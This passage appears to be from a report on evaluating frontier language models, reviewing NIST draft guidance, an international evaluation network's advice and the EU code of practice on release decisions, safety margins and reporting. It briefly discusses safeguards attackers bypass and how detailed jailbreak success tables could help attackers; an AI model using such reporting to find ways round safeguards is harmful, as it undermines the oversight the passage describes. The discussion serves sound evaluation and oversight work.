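Government guidance covers parts of this table, but none of the main documents covers all of it. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with sections on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. For the interval column, there is a companion publication in which NIST applied a statistical model to results from 22 language models on three tests. NIST found that in many cases this measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so developers would still have to check how well the method works for rare safety failures.

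The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, builds on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network advises evaluators to state in advance what they are measuring, to use the same scoring rules and graders for every model, and to check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample. If evaluators revise a test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. These records would make selective reporting easier to detect.

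The network is more flexible about prompts and settings, which it recommends keeping constant for some comparisons but adapting to each model when the aim is to find out the most that model can do. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things, so a report has to state which one it used. The guidance doesn't cover attack tests, measurements of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results, so it is little help with the attack rows or the release decision.

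The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the release decision. It is part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that shows developers of the most capable models how to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described it as the EU's clearest account of how it expects these developers to test their models. A developer that signs the code must define criteria for each large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It may release the model only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, so a good average can't make up for one unacceptable risk.

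The code also requires a safety margin. The upper end of a confidence interval provides part of that margin, but it covers only sampling error. Under the code, developers should also allow for other uncertainties, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and safeguards that attackers bypass. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the code, but Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

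Developers report to the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models. Their reports must include all relevant test results, explain the scoring, and compare results across model versions and settings. They must also compare the risks with and without safeguards, and give at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Each report must state what would invalidate the case for release, which is useful because new uses or new attacks can make an old table misleading. The code mainly covers large-scale risks and does not require a preference metric, so a company could comply without reporting a win rate beside its model's self-harm rate.

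Detailed reports can also help attackers. A table of success rates for each jailbreak method would show them which methods to try first, and publishing the successful prompts would give them attacks to copy. But an overall attack success rate or self-harm violation rate is of little use to an attacker. The EU code requires developers to give the AI Office the full report and, where necessary, to publish a summary without details that would weaken safeguards. Developers can similarly publish overall rates, sample sizes and intervals, and share the prompts and methods only with trusted evaluators.

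The code also allows developers to remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary. A company could misuse that exception to hide an embarrassing result. If it removes a row from the table, it should say so and explain why, and an outside evaluator who has seen the full table should say whether the missing result met the limit.
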